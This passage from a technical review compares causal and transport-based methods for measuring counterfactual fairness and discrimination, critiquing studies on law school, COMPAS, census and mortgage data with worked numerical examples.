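People described by two or more features have no obvious ranking. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. In its example, a man called Bob is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. Changing only his recorded sex would describe a very unusual woman. Replacing his height and weight separately with the women's values at the same percentiles can also produce combinations rare among women. Pairing the two groups as a whole, so that matched people differ as little as possible overall, gives him a counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg.

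Whether Bob would really have been that woman depends on how sex affects height and weight. De Lara and colleagues worked out when the pairing and the causal answer agree. Let f_a(u) be the features that a person with background factors u has in group a. The causal counterpart of someone with features x is

T*(x) = f_a′(f_a⁻¹(x))

which means inferring the background factors from the record and then recomputing the features for the other group. The cheapest pairing is the map T that minimises

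E[ ‖X − T(X)‖² | A = a ]

among all maps that turn group a's distribution of features into that of group a′. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. In a causal model without loops, the theorem is that T = T* if four conditions hold:

- A is unconfounded. None of the features causes A, and the hidden causes of A are independent of the hidden causes of the features.
- A person's features and group together determine their background factors.
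- The features have continuous distributions with finite variance in both groups.
- T* is the gradient of a convex function.

The proof uses the assumption that A is unconfounded. Under that assumption, the features recorded in each group have the distribution that everyone's features would have in that group, so the causal map turns one recorded distribution into the other. Earlier theorems by Yann Brenier and Robert McCann show that exactly one such map is the gradient of a convex function, and that this map also minimizes the average squared distance between original and mapped features.

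In the last condition, a convex function is bowl-shaped, and its gradient is the list of its slopes in each direction. With one feature, the condition means that a counterpart's value never falls as the person's value rises. With two, a small increase in a person's first feature must also change their counterpart's second feature by the same amount as an equal increase in the person's second feature would change the counterpart's first.

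Linear additive models meet this condition. In the equations M1 = −A + U1 and W = −A + M1 + U2, moving a woman to the men's group raises her M1 by 1 and her W by 2, whatever her record. A constant shift has the required symmetry because neither feature influences the other's shift. A woman with M1 = 0 and W = 0 therefore gets a counterpart with M1 = 1 and W = 2. The auditor doesn't need to know that M1 affects W, only that the model is linear and additive, because the shift then equals the difference between the groups' averages. Some other models also qualify, such as those in which changing group multiplies every feature by the same positive number and then adds a constant.

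### When the two come apart

De Lara and colleagues also give a model that meets every condition except the last:

X1 = U1

X2 = A·X1² + U2

The attribute does not affect X1. A person in group 0 with features (x1, x2) would have had (x1, x2 + x1²) in group 1. Raising x1 changes the counterpart's second feature, but raising x2 does not change the counterpart's first feature, so the symmetry fails.

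Take two people in group 0 with features (3, 0) and (2, 2). Their causal counterparts are (3, 9) and (2, 6), and the squared distances for those pairs sum to 81 + 16 = 97. Swapping the counterparts reduces the sum to 37 + 50 = 87, so minimizing the sum gives both people the wrong X1. If X1 were age and the groups were races, the method would compare people of different ages, even though race doesn't change a person's age.

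The pairing also depends on units. If the second feature is recorded in units ten times as large, the matching objective is 0.97 for the causal pairs and 2.85 for the swapped pairs, so minimizing it now selects the causal pairs for these two people. Rank pairing on one feature doesn't have this problem, because changing the units doesn't change anyone's percentile.

Confounding can be a bigger problem for rank pairing than an awkward equation. Silva discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about law school applicants with a disability that severely limits how long they can study. Anyone who has such a disability and still applies is probably exceptional. Suppose people's test scores without the disability would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, the disability takes off 20 points, and only people who score at least 60 apply. The median applicant with the disability has 70 and would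 have had 90 without it. The median applicant without the disability has 80. Rank pairing matches the 70 to the 80, so it estimates the disability's effect as 10 points, half its true size. The pairing is correct for the population as a whole but wrong for those who applied, because the two groups of applicants no longer have the same background factors.

Fawkes and colleagues present the case as a problem for counterfactual fairness itself. Silva replies that a model with the right causal equation would treat this applicant well. Suppose a score uses each person's results with and without the disability. The applicant who scored 70 with the disability would have scored 90 without it, while an applicant who scored 70 without the disability would have scored 50 with it, so the first applicant ranks higher. This answers the objection only for an analyst who has the equation, and an analyst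 would choose rank pairing to avoid needing one.

Causal models can also fail. De Lara and colleagues found that, on data about American law students, a simple linear causal model gave some Black students white counterparts with grade averages above 4.0, the highest possible. Transport kept the counterparts within a realistic range but paired unusual students badly. Overall, the two methods gave fairly similar results.

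### How to pass the test with a bad lender

De Lara and colleagues define a version of counterfactual fairness for pairings, in which a decision rule is fair if both members of every pair get the same result. The definition allows any pairing that reproduces both groups' distributions, not just the one that matches people most closely overall. A rule that passes under any such pairing satisfies demographic parity, because the two groups' results match one for one. They also prove the converse, that any classifier satisfying demographic parity passes the test under some pairing, and they regard this as an ethical risk.

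A lender could exploit this. Suppose group membership lowers every disadvantaged applicant's credit score by exactly 50 points, and the lender approves the two highest-scoring advantaged applicants and the two lowest-scoring disadvantaged ones.

| Rank in group | Disadvantaged applicant | Decision | Advantaged applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | refusal | 710 | approval |
| 2 | 640 | refusal | 690 | approval |
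| 3 | 620 | approval | 670 | refusal |
| 4 | 600 | approval | 650 | refusal |

The lender approves half of each group. When applicants are paired by rank, which is the causal pairing here, all four disadvantaged applicants get the opposite decision from their counterparts. But the lender could instead pair 600 with 690, 620 with 710, 640 with 650 and 660 with 670. Both members of every pair would then get the same decision, and the lender could claim to be counterfactually fair. De Lara and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a pairing must be able to justify it, unless legal experts have imposed one. FlipTest prevents this manipulation by fixing a cost function in advance, but someone still has to choose that function.

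### Is counterfactual fairness "basically" demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter use the same freedom to argue that the two standards are nearly equivalent. They treat the score as the background factor, which amounts to pairing people who have the same score. They take this freedom as a reason to doubt that counterfactual fairness adds much to the simpler standard, whereas De Lara and colleagues see it as a way to disguise unfairness.

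Rosenblatt and Witter support the argument with experiments on the law school data, predicting first-year grades. Three of the methods they test, Level 1, Level 2 and Level 3, come from Kusner and colleagues. Level 2 estimates each student's hidden knowledge and predicts from that alone. Level 3 predicts from the parts of the test score and earlier grades that race and sex do not explain. Rosenblatt and Witter compare these with two rank-based methods, which start from an ordinary regression on all the features, including race and sex, and pair people by predicted grade rather than by the features behind it. The first finds the percentile of each student's predicted grade among students of the same race and sex, then gives the student the prediction at that percentile of the whole population. The second does the same with averages and standard deviations, assuming the predictions follow bell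 curves.

The table gives each method's typical error and the p-value from a test of whether predictions tend to be higher in some of the four race-and-sex groups than in others. A p-value near zero is strong evidence of a difference.

| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everything | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Level 1, as they ran it | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
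| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rank, assuming bell curves | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Level 3 has a lower error than either rank-based method, though its predictions differ between groups. Rosenblatt and Witter's conclusion that the rank-based methods do better than all three levels on fairness, accuracy and speed is therefore not fully right about accuracy. Among the methods for which the test found no difference between groups, the rank-based ones are slightly more accurate than Level 2. A high p-value shows only that this test did not detect a difference, which doesn't prove that the groups' predictions have the same distribution.

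Silva objects to how Rosenblatt and Witter ran the comparison. Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect. Rosenblatt and Witter found that such features almost never exist in practice, so they used every feature except race and sex, which is the approach that counterfactual fairness was supposed to replace. Level 3 guarantees fairness only if its causal model is correct, and Silva considers it meaningless to say that a method satisfies counterfactual fairness when its model is wrong. The p-value for Level 3 supports him. If race and sex are unconfounded, a correct model would leave no group differences in the predictions, so the differences are evidence against the model, not against the definition of counterfactual fairness.

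The other disagreement is about the order of people within a group. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that someone who does better than another member of their group under unfair conditions should also do better under fair ones, which the rank-based methods guarantee. Among 40 Black men they drew at random from the data, the order of predicted grades was the same under both rank-based methods and the regression, but changed a great deal from one level to the next.

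Silva found this unsurprising, since moving everyone in a group to the same percentile of another group can't change their order, and the three levels use different information to predict a very noisy outcome. He then applied the percentile method once to students' real first-year grades and once to the regression's predictions. The two rankings agreed only weakly, which makes it hard to see why the regression's order should be preserved. The argument for keeping that order also has a gap, because unfair conditions may not affect everyone in a group equally. If discrimination held back only some members, they would move up the group's ranking in a fair world.

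Rank pairing therefore makes the causal assumption that changing group would not change anyone's rank. Silva points out that each person could have a separate background factor for each group, in which case the counterfactual score depends on how the two factors are correlated. For the disadvantaged applicant with a credit score of 640, rank pairing assumes a correlation of 1 and gives 690. A correlation of −1 would give 710, because someone just below average in one group would be just above average in the other. Keeping the order seems much more plausible than reversing it, but that is a judgement rather than a finding.

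Silva accepts that demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. If X = wA + U, any weighted sum of X and A that is independent of A must be a multiple of X − wA, plus perhaps a constant. Since X − wA is U, the score is counterfactually fair. This result holds for weighted sums but not for decision rules in general. The lender that approved its worst disadvantaged applicants satisfied demographic parity under the same kind of causal model, yet every one of its decisions depended on group.

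Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ even more when some causal paths are considered acceptable. Silva notes that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple relation to demographic parity. In a case like Berkeley's, equalising overall admission rates could require treating applicants unequally within departments.

### Moving mediators one at a time

An analyst who knows the order in which the mediators arise can do better than the cheapest pairing of all the features at once. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, apply rank pairing to one variable at a time, following the arrows of the causal graph. For a woman with mediators m and w, where M1 affects W, the steps are

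m* = F₀⁻¹(F₁(m))

w* = F₀⁻¹(F₁(w | m) | m*)

The first line replaces her career history with the one at the same percentile among men. The second finds the percentile of her test result among women with her original history, then takes the result at that percentile among men with the new history.

The woman in the earlier example has M1 = 0 and W = 0. Women's M1 averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so her M1 is at the 84th percentile among women. The 84th percentile of M1 among men is 1. Among women with M1 = 0, W averages −1, so her W is also at the 84th percentile. Among men with M1 = 1, W averages 1 and its 84th percentile is 2. Her counterpart is therefore a man with M1 = 1 and W = 2, the same as before.

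Sequential transport succeeds in the model X2 = A·X1² + U2, where optimal transport failed. X1 has the same distribution in both groups, so the first step doesn't change it. The second step compares people with the same X1. Among them, the groups' X2 distributions differ only by the constant x1², so the method adds x1² to X2 and recovers the causal counterpart. Unlike optimal transport, it also doesn't depend on the variables' units, because each step uses only percentiles. Sequential transport is the limit of optimal transport as changes to earlier variables are penalized ever more heavily relative to changes to later ones.

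Sequential transport needs the causal graph but not the structural equations. If the graph puts the variables in the wrong order, the counterparts will usually be wrong too. The method also assumes that people keep their rank at every step, so Silva's objection still applies.

### Direct and indirect effects in the COMPAS data

In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) use the method to split a group difference into direct and indirect effects. They move each person's mediators to the other group's distribution and predict the outcome from the moved mediators, first with a model fitted to the person's own group and then with one fitted to the other group. The indirect effect is the change in the prediction from moving the mediators, and the direct effect is the further change from switching models.

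For the lender, moving the advantaged applicants to the disadvantaged group's bands gives an indirect effect of −0.12 and a direct effect of −0.16, the same as matching from the disadvantaged side. Any pairing that puts 40% of the applicants in the high band would give the same averages, because they do not depend on which applicants move, so the choice of pairing matters only for claims about particular people.

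Fernandes Machado and colleagues apply their method to real data from COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. The outcome is whether a defendant reoffended within two years, and the mediators are age, number of prior offences and severity of the charge. They move the non-white defendants' records to the white defendants' distribution. They compare their method with five others, including fairadapt, a software package that also preserves percentiles along a causal graph.

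| Method | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mediation model | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Fairadapt | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neural network model of the equations | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Optimal transport, all features at once | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Optimal transport with a penalty | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sequential transport | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Using sequential transport, Fernandes Machado and colleagues estimate that non-white defendants' reoffending rate would be 8 percentage points lower if they had white defendants' records and if those records were related to reoffending as they are for white defendants. They attribute about two-thirds of this difference to the mediators, mostly prior offences and the severity of the charge, though the rounded figures in the table give three-quarters.

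The three transport methods should give the same total. If a method moves the records exactly to the white defendants' distribution, its total is the difference between the two groups' recorded reoffending rates, which can be calculated without pairing anyone. But the totals run from 0.00 to −0.09, so at least one method must have missed the target distribution or predicted the outcome badly. Comparing each total with the difference in rates would have shown which method was wrong. With errors this large, the 2 points of direct effect are too small to rely on.

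The direct effect here is the part of the gap in reoffending that the three mediators don't explain. It doesn't measure discrimination by a court or the COMPAS tool, because reoffending is neither a court's decision nor a COMPAS score. The graph includes an arrow from race to age, so the method counts the age difference between the groups as an indirect effect of race, although age belongs more naturally among the covariates that race does not affect.

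Fernandes Machado and colleagues say the COMPAS figures are not identified causal effects of race, though they label them "average causal effects" in the caption of their results table. They give race no causes in their graph, and describe this as a convention, not a claim that race is unconfounded. For a causal reading, race would have to be unconfounded, perhaps after adjusting for covariates, and no unrecorded factor could affect both the mediators and reoffending. They also need enough non-white defendants with records like the transported ones, because otherwise the outcome model would have to extrapolate. Without the confounding conditions, they call the result a distributional breakdown of the difference between groups.

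### Using ranks for path-specific effects

Fernandes Machado and colleagues mention path-specific effects as a possible extension, in which the method would move mediators along only some paths. The linear example shows how this could work. Suppose only the path A → W → Y is acceptable, and take the woman with M1 = 0 and W = 0 again. Her career history moves to the men's distribution as before, which gives M1 = 1. Her test result should reflect the new history but still follow the women's distribution, so the second step finds her rank among women with M1 = 0, the 84th percentile, and takes the value at that rank among women with M1 = 1. W averages 0 in that group, and the 84th percentile is 1. Her corrected record is (1, 1), the same as with Chiappa and Gillam's method, which needs the equations.

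Pairing by rank gives an answer even when there is a recanting witness, as there is for the construction firm if the route through both mediators is also acceptable. Two populations fitted the firm's files equally well, with disallowed effects of −0.036 and +0.072. Pairing career histories by rank changes as few people's histories as possible, which leaves no one who would take a break only as a man. That matches the first population exactly, so the answer is −0.036. The first population may well be the more realistic one, but the pairing selects it by assumption, and an auditor who reports −0.036 should also report that +0.072 fits the files equally well.

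## What have the two approaches found on real data?

Most studies of recorded decisions compare an applicant with real people from the other group, as situation testing does. The studies differ in how much causal knowledge they use to choose those people. Situation-testing studies count refusals instead of approvals, so a positive difference means the disadvantaged group does worse.

### Using causes to choose the neighbours

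A basic situation test measures similarity on all the recorded features, even those the decision-maker ignored, so it can choose poor matches. Suppose a lender considers only income and refuses a Black applicant who earns 40,000. One white applicant earns 41,000 and lives 10 kilometres from her. Another earns 48,000 and lives 1 kilometre away. If the test measures income in thousands and address in kilometres, the second applicant is the closer match (about 8 units away, against 10). If the lender approved him for his higher income, the test would wrongly count her refusal as evidence of racial discrimination.

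Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, use a causal graph to avoid this. They match only on the direct causes of the decision and use the size of each feature's effect on the decision to measure similarity. They don't estimate what the applicant's income would have been in the other group. If the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes, the remaining difference is the direct effect of race. They report good accuracy on one real dataset, but a real dataset alone can't confirm this because real records never list who suffered discrimination.

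A second way to deal with loose matches is to reweight the neighbours. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, take a person's 15 nearest neighbours of either sex and subtract the share of men refused from the share of women refused. They then weight each man by e/(1 − e), where e is his propensity score, here the estimated probability that someone with his record is a woman, so men whose records look like women's count for more.

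In their worked example, 4 of the 7 women and 3 of the 8 men among the 15 neighbours were refused. The unweighted difference in refusal rates is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196. If the five successful men have a propensity score of 0.8, each has a weight of 4, and the difference rises to 4/7 − 3/23 = 0.441. If they have a score of 0, they drop out, and the difference falls to 4/7 − 3/3 = −0.429. The same 15 decisions can therefore look like strong discrimination against women or strong favouritism towards them, depending on the weights.

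Qureshi and colleagues tried this on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 American census records, treating an income above $50,000 as the favourable decision. Weighting mostly lowered the measured discrimination against women. On data from 1,994 American communities, with a low rate of violent crime as the favourable decision, weighting raised the measured discrimination against communities with a Black majority. Neither dataset records actual decisions. A person's income reflects many employers and choices, and nobody decides a community's crime rate, so it is hard to say who would have discriminated.

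Qureshi and colleagues treat marital status and working hours as confounders because these variables predict both sex and income. But both are better seen as mediators, so adjusting for them leaves something close to the direct effect of sex on income. The estimates therefore leave out any part of the income gap that arises because women work fewer paid hours. On this measure, unmarried women (including divorced, separated and widowed women) had an average disadvantage of 20.2 points, while married women had an advantage of 1.2 points.

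In their most useful check, they picked a group, such as divorced people, and changed 80% of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, regardless of sex. This cuts the success rates of divorced men and women to a fifth, so any gap between them should shrink by the same factor. The weighted difference did fall, especially among people with high propensity scores, while the unweighted one barely moved. This supports the weighting, although the true gap before the change is unknown.

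### Two comparison groups for one complainant

Counterfactual situation testing, which Alvarez and Ruggieri introduced in 2023 and extended in 2025, uses a causal model for more than the distance. For a woman who complains about a lender, the steps are:

1. Use the causal model to compute the record she would have had as a man.
2. Find the k women whose records are closest to her actual record.
3. Find the k men whose records are closest to the record she would have had as a man.
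4. Subtract the share of refusals among the men from the share among the women.
5. Flag her case if the difference exceeds a tolerance, which was 0 in the main experiments, and calculate a confidence interval for it.

The distance between two records is the average of the differences in each feature, with numerical differences divided by the feature's range.

Ordinary situation testing differs only in step 3, where it matches the woman with men whose records are close to her actual one. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's example, she has a salary of 35,000 and about 7,000 in her account, and as a man she would have had 50,796 and 13,852. The ordinary test compares her with men earning about 35,000, while the new method compares her with men earning about 51,000. The ordinary test is therefore meant to measure the direct effect of sex, and the new one the total effect.

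### The simulated loans

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested both methods on 5,000 simulated loan applications, 1,712 of them from women. Being a woman lowers salary by 15,000 on average and account balance by 5,700. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000, regardless of sex. An average man scores 250,000 on this scale and an average woman 206,500.

The table shows how many women each method flags. Counterfactual fairness flags a woman if the bank refused her but would have approved her if she were a man. The last version of the new method includes the woman and her male counterpart among the neighbours.

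| Method | k = 15 | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 84 | 204 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 342 | 534 |
| The same, counting the woman and her counterpart | 420 | 453 | 557 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 376 | 376 |

Alvarez and Ruggieri present the higher counts as an advantage, but each question has a different known answer in these data. The bank's rule ignores sex, so the direct effect of sex is zero for every applicant. Ordinary situation testing should therefore have flagged no one, and all 55 of its flags are errors.

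The errors come from loose matching near the cut-off. Across the 55 cases, the neighbouring women's average salary and balance give a score of about 224,800, just below the cut-off, while the neighbouring men's averages give about 227,900, just above it. When the sign is reversed to look for women whom the bank favoured, the ordinary test flags 45, and the correct count is again 0.

Counterfactual fairness gives nearly the right answer for the total effect. Alvarez and Ruggieri report approval rates of 13.5% for women and 40% for men, but these seem to be shares of all applicants, since they add up to the overall rate of 53.5%. The rates within each sex would then be about 39% and 61%, a gap of 21 points. Being a woman only ever lowers an applicant's score in this simulation, so the gap should equal the share of women who would have received a different decision as men. Under counterfactual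 fairness, that share is 376 of 1,712 women, or 22%.

The extra flags from counterfactual situation testing are harder to defend. With k = 15, the version that counts each woman and her male counterpart in the comparison groups flags all 376 women plus 44 others. In those 44 cases, the bank refused none of the men in the comparison group, including the woman's own counterpart. Since the bank would have approved these women as men and they aren't among the 376, it must have approved their actual applications too. The method flagged them because the bank refused some women with slightly lower scores.

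Counts also rise with k for reasons unrelated to discrimination. If k grew until the groups included everyone, the difference for each woman would be the gap between the two sexes' refusal rates, and the method would flag all 1,712 women. The counts also depend on the zero tolerance. With k = 30, raising the tolerance to 0.05 cuts the flags from 434 to 309. One decision changes the refusal rate in a group of 31 by 0.032 and two change it by 0.065, so in the 125 cases that disappear, the groups differed by only one decision.

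### Counterfactually fair but flagged

Alvarez and Ruggieri prove that a decision can be counterfactually fair for a person whom their method flags, and counterfactually unfair for a person whom it doesn't. Suppose the lender refuses both a woman and her male counterpart. The method flags her if the refusal rate among her neighbours exceeds the rate among his by more than a tolerance τ. If all of her neighbours fall below the lender's cut-off, but less than a share 1 − τ of his do, the difference is greater than 1 − (1 − τ) = τ and the method flags her. In the reverse case, the lender treats the woman and her counterpart differently, but the refusal rates among their neighbours are equal, so the method doesn't flag her.

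In a small example of both, a lender approves applicants with credit scores of 660 or more, and being a woman lowers a score by 10 points. The women's scores are 642, 644, 646, 654, 656 and 661, and the men's are 640, 658, 661 and 690. Each comparison group has two people, not counting the woman and her counterpart.

| | Woman with 644 | Woman with 656 |
|---|---|---|
| Her decision | refusal | refusal |
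| Her score and decision as a man | 654, refusal | 666, approval |
| Counterfactually fair? | yes | no |
| Nearest women | 642 and 646, both refused | 654 refused, 661 approved |
| Men nearest to her counterpart | 658 refused, 661 approved | 661 approved, 658 refused |
| Difference in refusals | +0.5 | 0 |
| Flagged? | yes | no |

If the causal model is right, counterfactual fairness gives the correct answer for both women. Alvarez and Ruggieri defend their method by arguing that courts want evidence that rules out chance. That makes sense for loan officers, whose decisions vary. The version that leaves out the pair also doesn't require knowing how the lender would have treated the counterpart. But the simulated bank applies a fixed formula, so an auditor could enter the counterpart's record and see the decision.

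The confidence intervals don't cover the main uncertainty either. They reflect how much the decisions vary within each group, not whether the counterpart's salary and balance are right. In one case, the bank refused all 16 women and none of the 16 men, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, implying no uncertainty despite the small sample. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that exact methods exist for small samples.

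### Law school applicants with invented decisions

Alvarez and Ruggieri's second test uses real records of 21,790 American law school applicants, a causal model from Kusner and colleagues, and invented admission decisions. The decision rule adds 0.6 times an applicant's grade average to 0.4 times their entrance test score and admits anyone above 20.8, a cut-off based on Yale's median entry requirements. The test can add up to 19.2 points and grades only 2.4, because the test is out of 48 and grades are out of 4. The rule admits 505 applicants.

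| Method | Race, k = 15 | Race, k = 250 | Sex, k = 15 | Sex, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 33 | 78 | 77 | 484 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 256 | 503 | 78 | 493 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 231 | 231 | 56 | 56 |

The two situation tests disagree widely for race but nearly agree for sex, presumably because sex changes grades and test scores very little in the model, so a woman's counterpart has almost the same record as she does. The rule uses neither race nor sex, so the direct effect is again zero and every flag from ordinary situation testing is an error. Ordinary situation testing flags 484 women at k = 250, which suggests that most of the new method's 493 flags also come from distant neighbours.

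No one can check the total effects here, because that would require knowing what grades and test scores each applicant would have had as a member of another group. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the causal model as a view that the people involved in a case have agreed on, and their results as initial evidence that a decision-maker can still rebut by justifying its criteria.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also test for discrimination on race and sex together. European law recognises *multiple* discrimination, where a person suffers discrimination on each ground separately, but not *intersectional* discrimination, which affects people because they belong to both groups at once. With k = 15, the method finds multiple discrimination against 8 non-white women and intersectional discrimination against 130. They present this as the first evidence for a concern that legal scholars have raised.

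The size of the difference depends heavily on the definitions. Among the women flagged only in the intersectional sense, the refusal rates in the two comparison groups were on average 96% and 94% in the test for sex, 93% and 23% in the test for race, and 93% and 1% in the combined test. Race alone accounts for most of the gap in the combined test. These women do not count as victims of multiple discrimination because the test for sex shows almost no gap, but a claim based on race alone would still succeed for many of them. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that lawyers often advise complainants to rely on the dominant ground.

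### Matched pairs of mortgage applicants

Ghoba and Colaner (2021), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, used real decisions on a much larger scale. Their data were American home-purchase applications from 2019, including 2,824,322 from non-Hispanic White applicants and 362,652 from Black applicants. Lenders approved 89.8% of the White applicants and 76.7% of the Black applicants. Ghoba and Colaner paired Black applicants with White applicants of the same sex, in the same state and in the same brackets for income, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, whose loans had the same type and lien status. They found matches for 339,849 Black applicants and left out the other 22,803. After matching, the gaps in approval and interest rates were smaller but did not close.

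Ghoba and Colaner call the pairs counterfactuals in Kusner and colleagues' sense, but that doesn't fit their own causal graph, in which race affects income and the other financial variables. The matched difference is at best a path-specific effect. It includes any direct effect of race and any effect through variables they did not match on, especially credit score, which is missing from the public data. If credit scores share a hidden cause with income or debt, the matched difference isn't a path-specific effect either. The result therefore can't settle a dispute like the one over Navy Federal.

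They then trained models on the data and measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between the two predictions in a pair. These are the figures for models that predict the probability of approval:

| Training | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| All features, including race | 0.077 | 0.037 |
| Without race | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Matched pairs, without race | 0.024 | 0.007 |
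| The same, with outcomes swapped at random within pairs | 0.025 | 0.006 |

Removing race made by far the biggest difference, and matching added nothing. A model that doesn't use race can give two people different predictions only if their other features differ. One income bracket runs from 53,000 to 107,000, so two "exact" matches can have very different incomes. The last three rows therefore measure how inexact the matching is, and they would look the same if the model were completely fair, so they don't support Ghoba and Colaner's conclusion that balancing the data doesn't make a model perfectly fair. The 0.077 and 0.037 are also partly due to inexact matching, so they overstate the effect of using race.

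### Taking the direct effect out of a model

Even a model that doesn't use race can learn some of the bias in past decisions through other features. In the first example, if the lender's two groups are the same size, the approval rate for low-band applicants is 40 points lower than for high-band applicants in the advantaged group and 50 points lower in the disadvantaged group, an average of 45. A model trained on credit band alone learns approval rates of about 0.86 and 0.37, a difference of almost 50 points. It penalises the low band too heavily because low-band applicants are more likely to be in the disadvantaged group.

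Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, try to prevent this. They define a model as fair if it does not learn the controlled direct effect of the protected attribute, given a set of features that are fair to use. Their target lies midway between the two groups' rates, which for the lender is 0.85 in the high band and 0.40 in the low band. This brings the difference between the bands back to 45 points. The gap between the groups falls from 14.9 points to 13.5, and the rest remains because fewer disadvantaged applicants are in the high band.

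Comparing people who match on every one of dozens of features is impractical at every step of training, so Di Stefano and colleagues compare people with the same propensity score. Among these people, the two groups have the same mix of features, so the difference in their average outcomes is an average direct effect. Gains for some people and equal losses for others would cancel out in this average, so Di Stefano and colleagues assume that people with the same score have roughly the same direct effect. They also prove that averaging over the scores of one group gives the natural direct effect for that group.

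At each step of training, they regress the model's predictions on the propensity score and the protected attribute. They add a penalty if the attribute's coefficient is not zero or if the predictions change more steeply with the propensity score than the target does. For a model that never sees the attribute, that coefficient should already be close to zero if the propensity scores are accurate, because the two groups have the same distribution of features at any given score. The penalty therefore acts mainly by limiting steepness.

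The true coefficients are known in the simulated data. Some features affect the outcome and differ between groups, while others are only proxies for the group, which a fair model should ignore. With a strong penalty, the coefficients on the proxies fell towards zero and the others stayed close to their true pattern. A penalty that pushed the groups' average predictions together gave coefficients far from the true ones.

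The results on real data are harder to judge. On the Adult dataset, the gap between men and women in an XGBoost model's favourable predictions fell from 0.10 to 0.06, and accuracy fell from about 0.85 to 0.83. On private records of 71,809 customers from the credit agency Experian, the gap between people under and over 50 fell from 0.28 to 0.09, and precision fell from 0.96 to 0.89. These gaps include indirect effects that the method is supposed to keep, so we can't tell from them whether it removed the right amount.

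### Matching on merit without a causal graph

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* uses matched pairs to compare how a model reaches its predictions. It pairs each applicant with the person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar financial features. A technique called integrated gradients divides each person's prediction among their features, and the study scores how much the pair's divisions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). If the predictions agree but the divisions differ too much, the study counts the pair as a case of hidden bias.

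On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, three methods that aim to equalise error rates between men and women left about 90% of people in this class. A model trained to give partners similar explanations reduced it to 17%. On American mortgage data from 2024, with race as the protected attribute, the same training cut hidden bias from 51% to 1%. The average difference in explanations fell from 0.36 to 0.16 according to the results table, although the text gives 0.26.

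The simulated data cast doubt on the measure. Their outcomes depend only on financial features unrelated to group, and an ordinary model predicted them almost perfectly. Such a model would gain little accuracy from using group or its proxies, yet the study classed 39% of people as cases of hidden bias. This may be because, by the study's own theorem, the difference between partners' explanations for a feature is roughly the difference in their values multiplied by the model's sensitivity to that feature. Two applicants with different incomes will therefore get different explanations even from a perfectly fair model.

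Matching on the recorded outcome also hides any discrimination in that outcome. In the mortgage data, the recorded outcome is presumably the lender's decision, since the public records don't include repayments. A qualified Black applicant whom a lender refused because of race would then be matched with a refused White applicant. Both applicants in every pair would have the same recorded decision, however much the lenders discriminated, so the pairs can't be used to measure the effect of race on those decisions. The study doesn't present them as causal counterfactuals.

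### When the methods disagree

Three of these studies use the Adult data, and each holds different variables fixed. Qureshi and colleagues match on marital status, so any effect of sex on income through marriage drops out of their estimate. Di Stefano and colleagues exclude marital status from their fair features and point out that effects through excluded variables then become part of the direct effect. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* excludes education from its matching as well. Different bias estimates from these studies would not show that any of them had made a mistake, because they measure different sets of paths.

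Other disagreements do show errors, as when the transport methods gave different totals for the COMPAS data. A method can also give a wrong answer to a sensible question. In the simulated bank, ordinary situation testing found direct discrimination by a rule that ignores sex.

None of the real datasets contains the decision an applicant would have received as a member of the other group, so only the simulations have fully known answers like the bank's. The closest substitute is to add a bias of known size to real records and see whether a method recovers it. Among these studies, only Qureshi and colleagues did something similar, so the answers are partly known for their altered records.

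## Who decides which paths are fair, and can race be varied at all?

The studies of the Adult census data held different variables fixed, and each choice involved a moral judgement. An analyst who matches on a variable accepts it as a reason for the groups to get different results, even if they chose it only because it was in the dataset.

Suppose a lender ignores race and considers only credit band and neighbourhood. In the high band, it approves 90% of applicants from the south of a town and 70% from the north. In the low band, it approves 50% from the south and 30% from the north. Among disadvantaged applicants, 40% are in the high band and 75% live in the north. Among advantaged applicants, 70% are in the high band and 25% live in the north. Within each group, band and neighbourhood are unrelated. The lender therefore approves 51% of disadvantaged applicants and 73% of advantaged ones.

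| Matched on | Matched difference | Accepted as a reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.22 | Neither |
| Band | −0.10 | Band |
| Neighbourhood | −0.12 | Neighbourhood |
| Both | 0 | Both |

The lender's decisions are the same in every row. Credit band looks like the better excuse, because it presumably predicts repayment, while penalising people for their address looks like redlining. But the lender could reply that location affects the value of the house securing the loan, and a critic could reply that earlier discrimination helped put people in the low band. (When one mediator affects another, as with career breaks and the strength test, matching on the acceptable one may not be enough.)

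### What American law accepts

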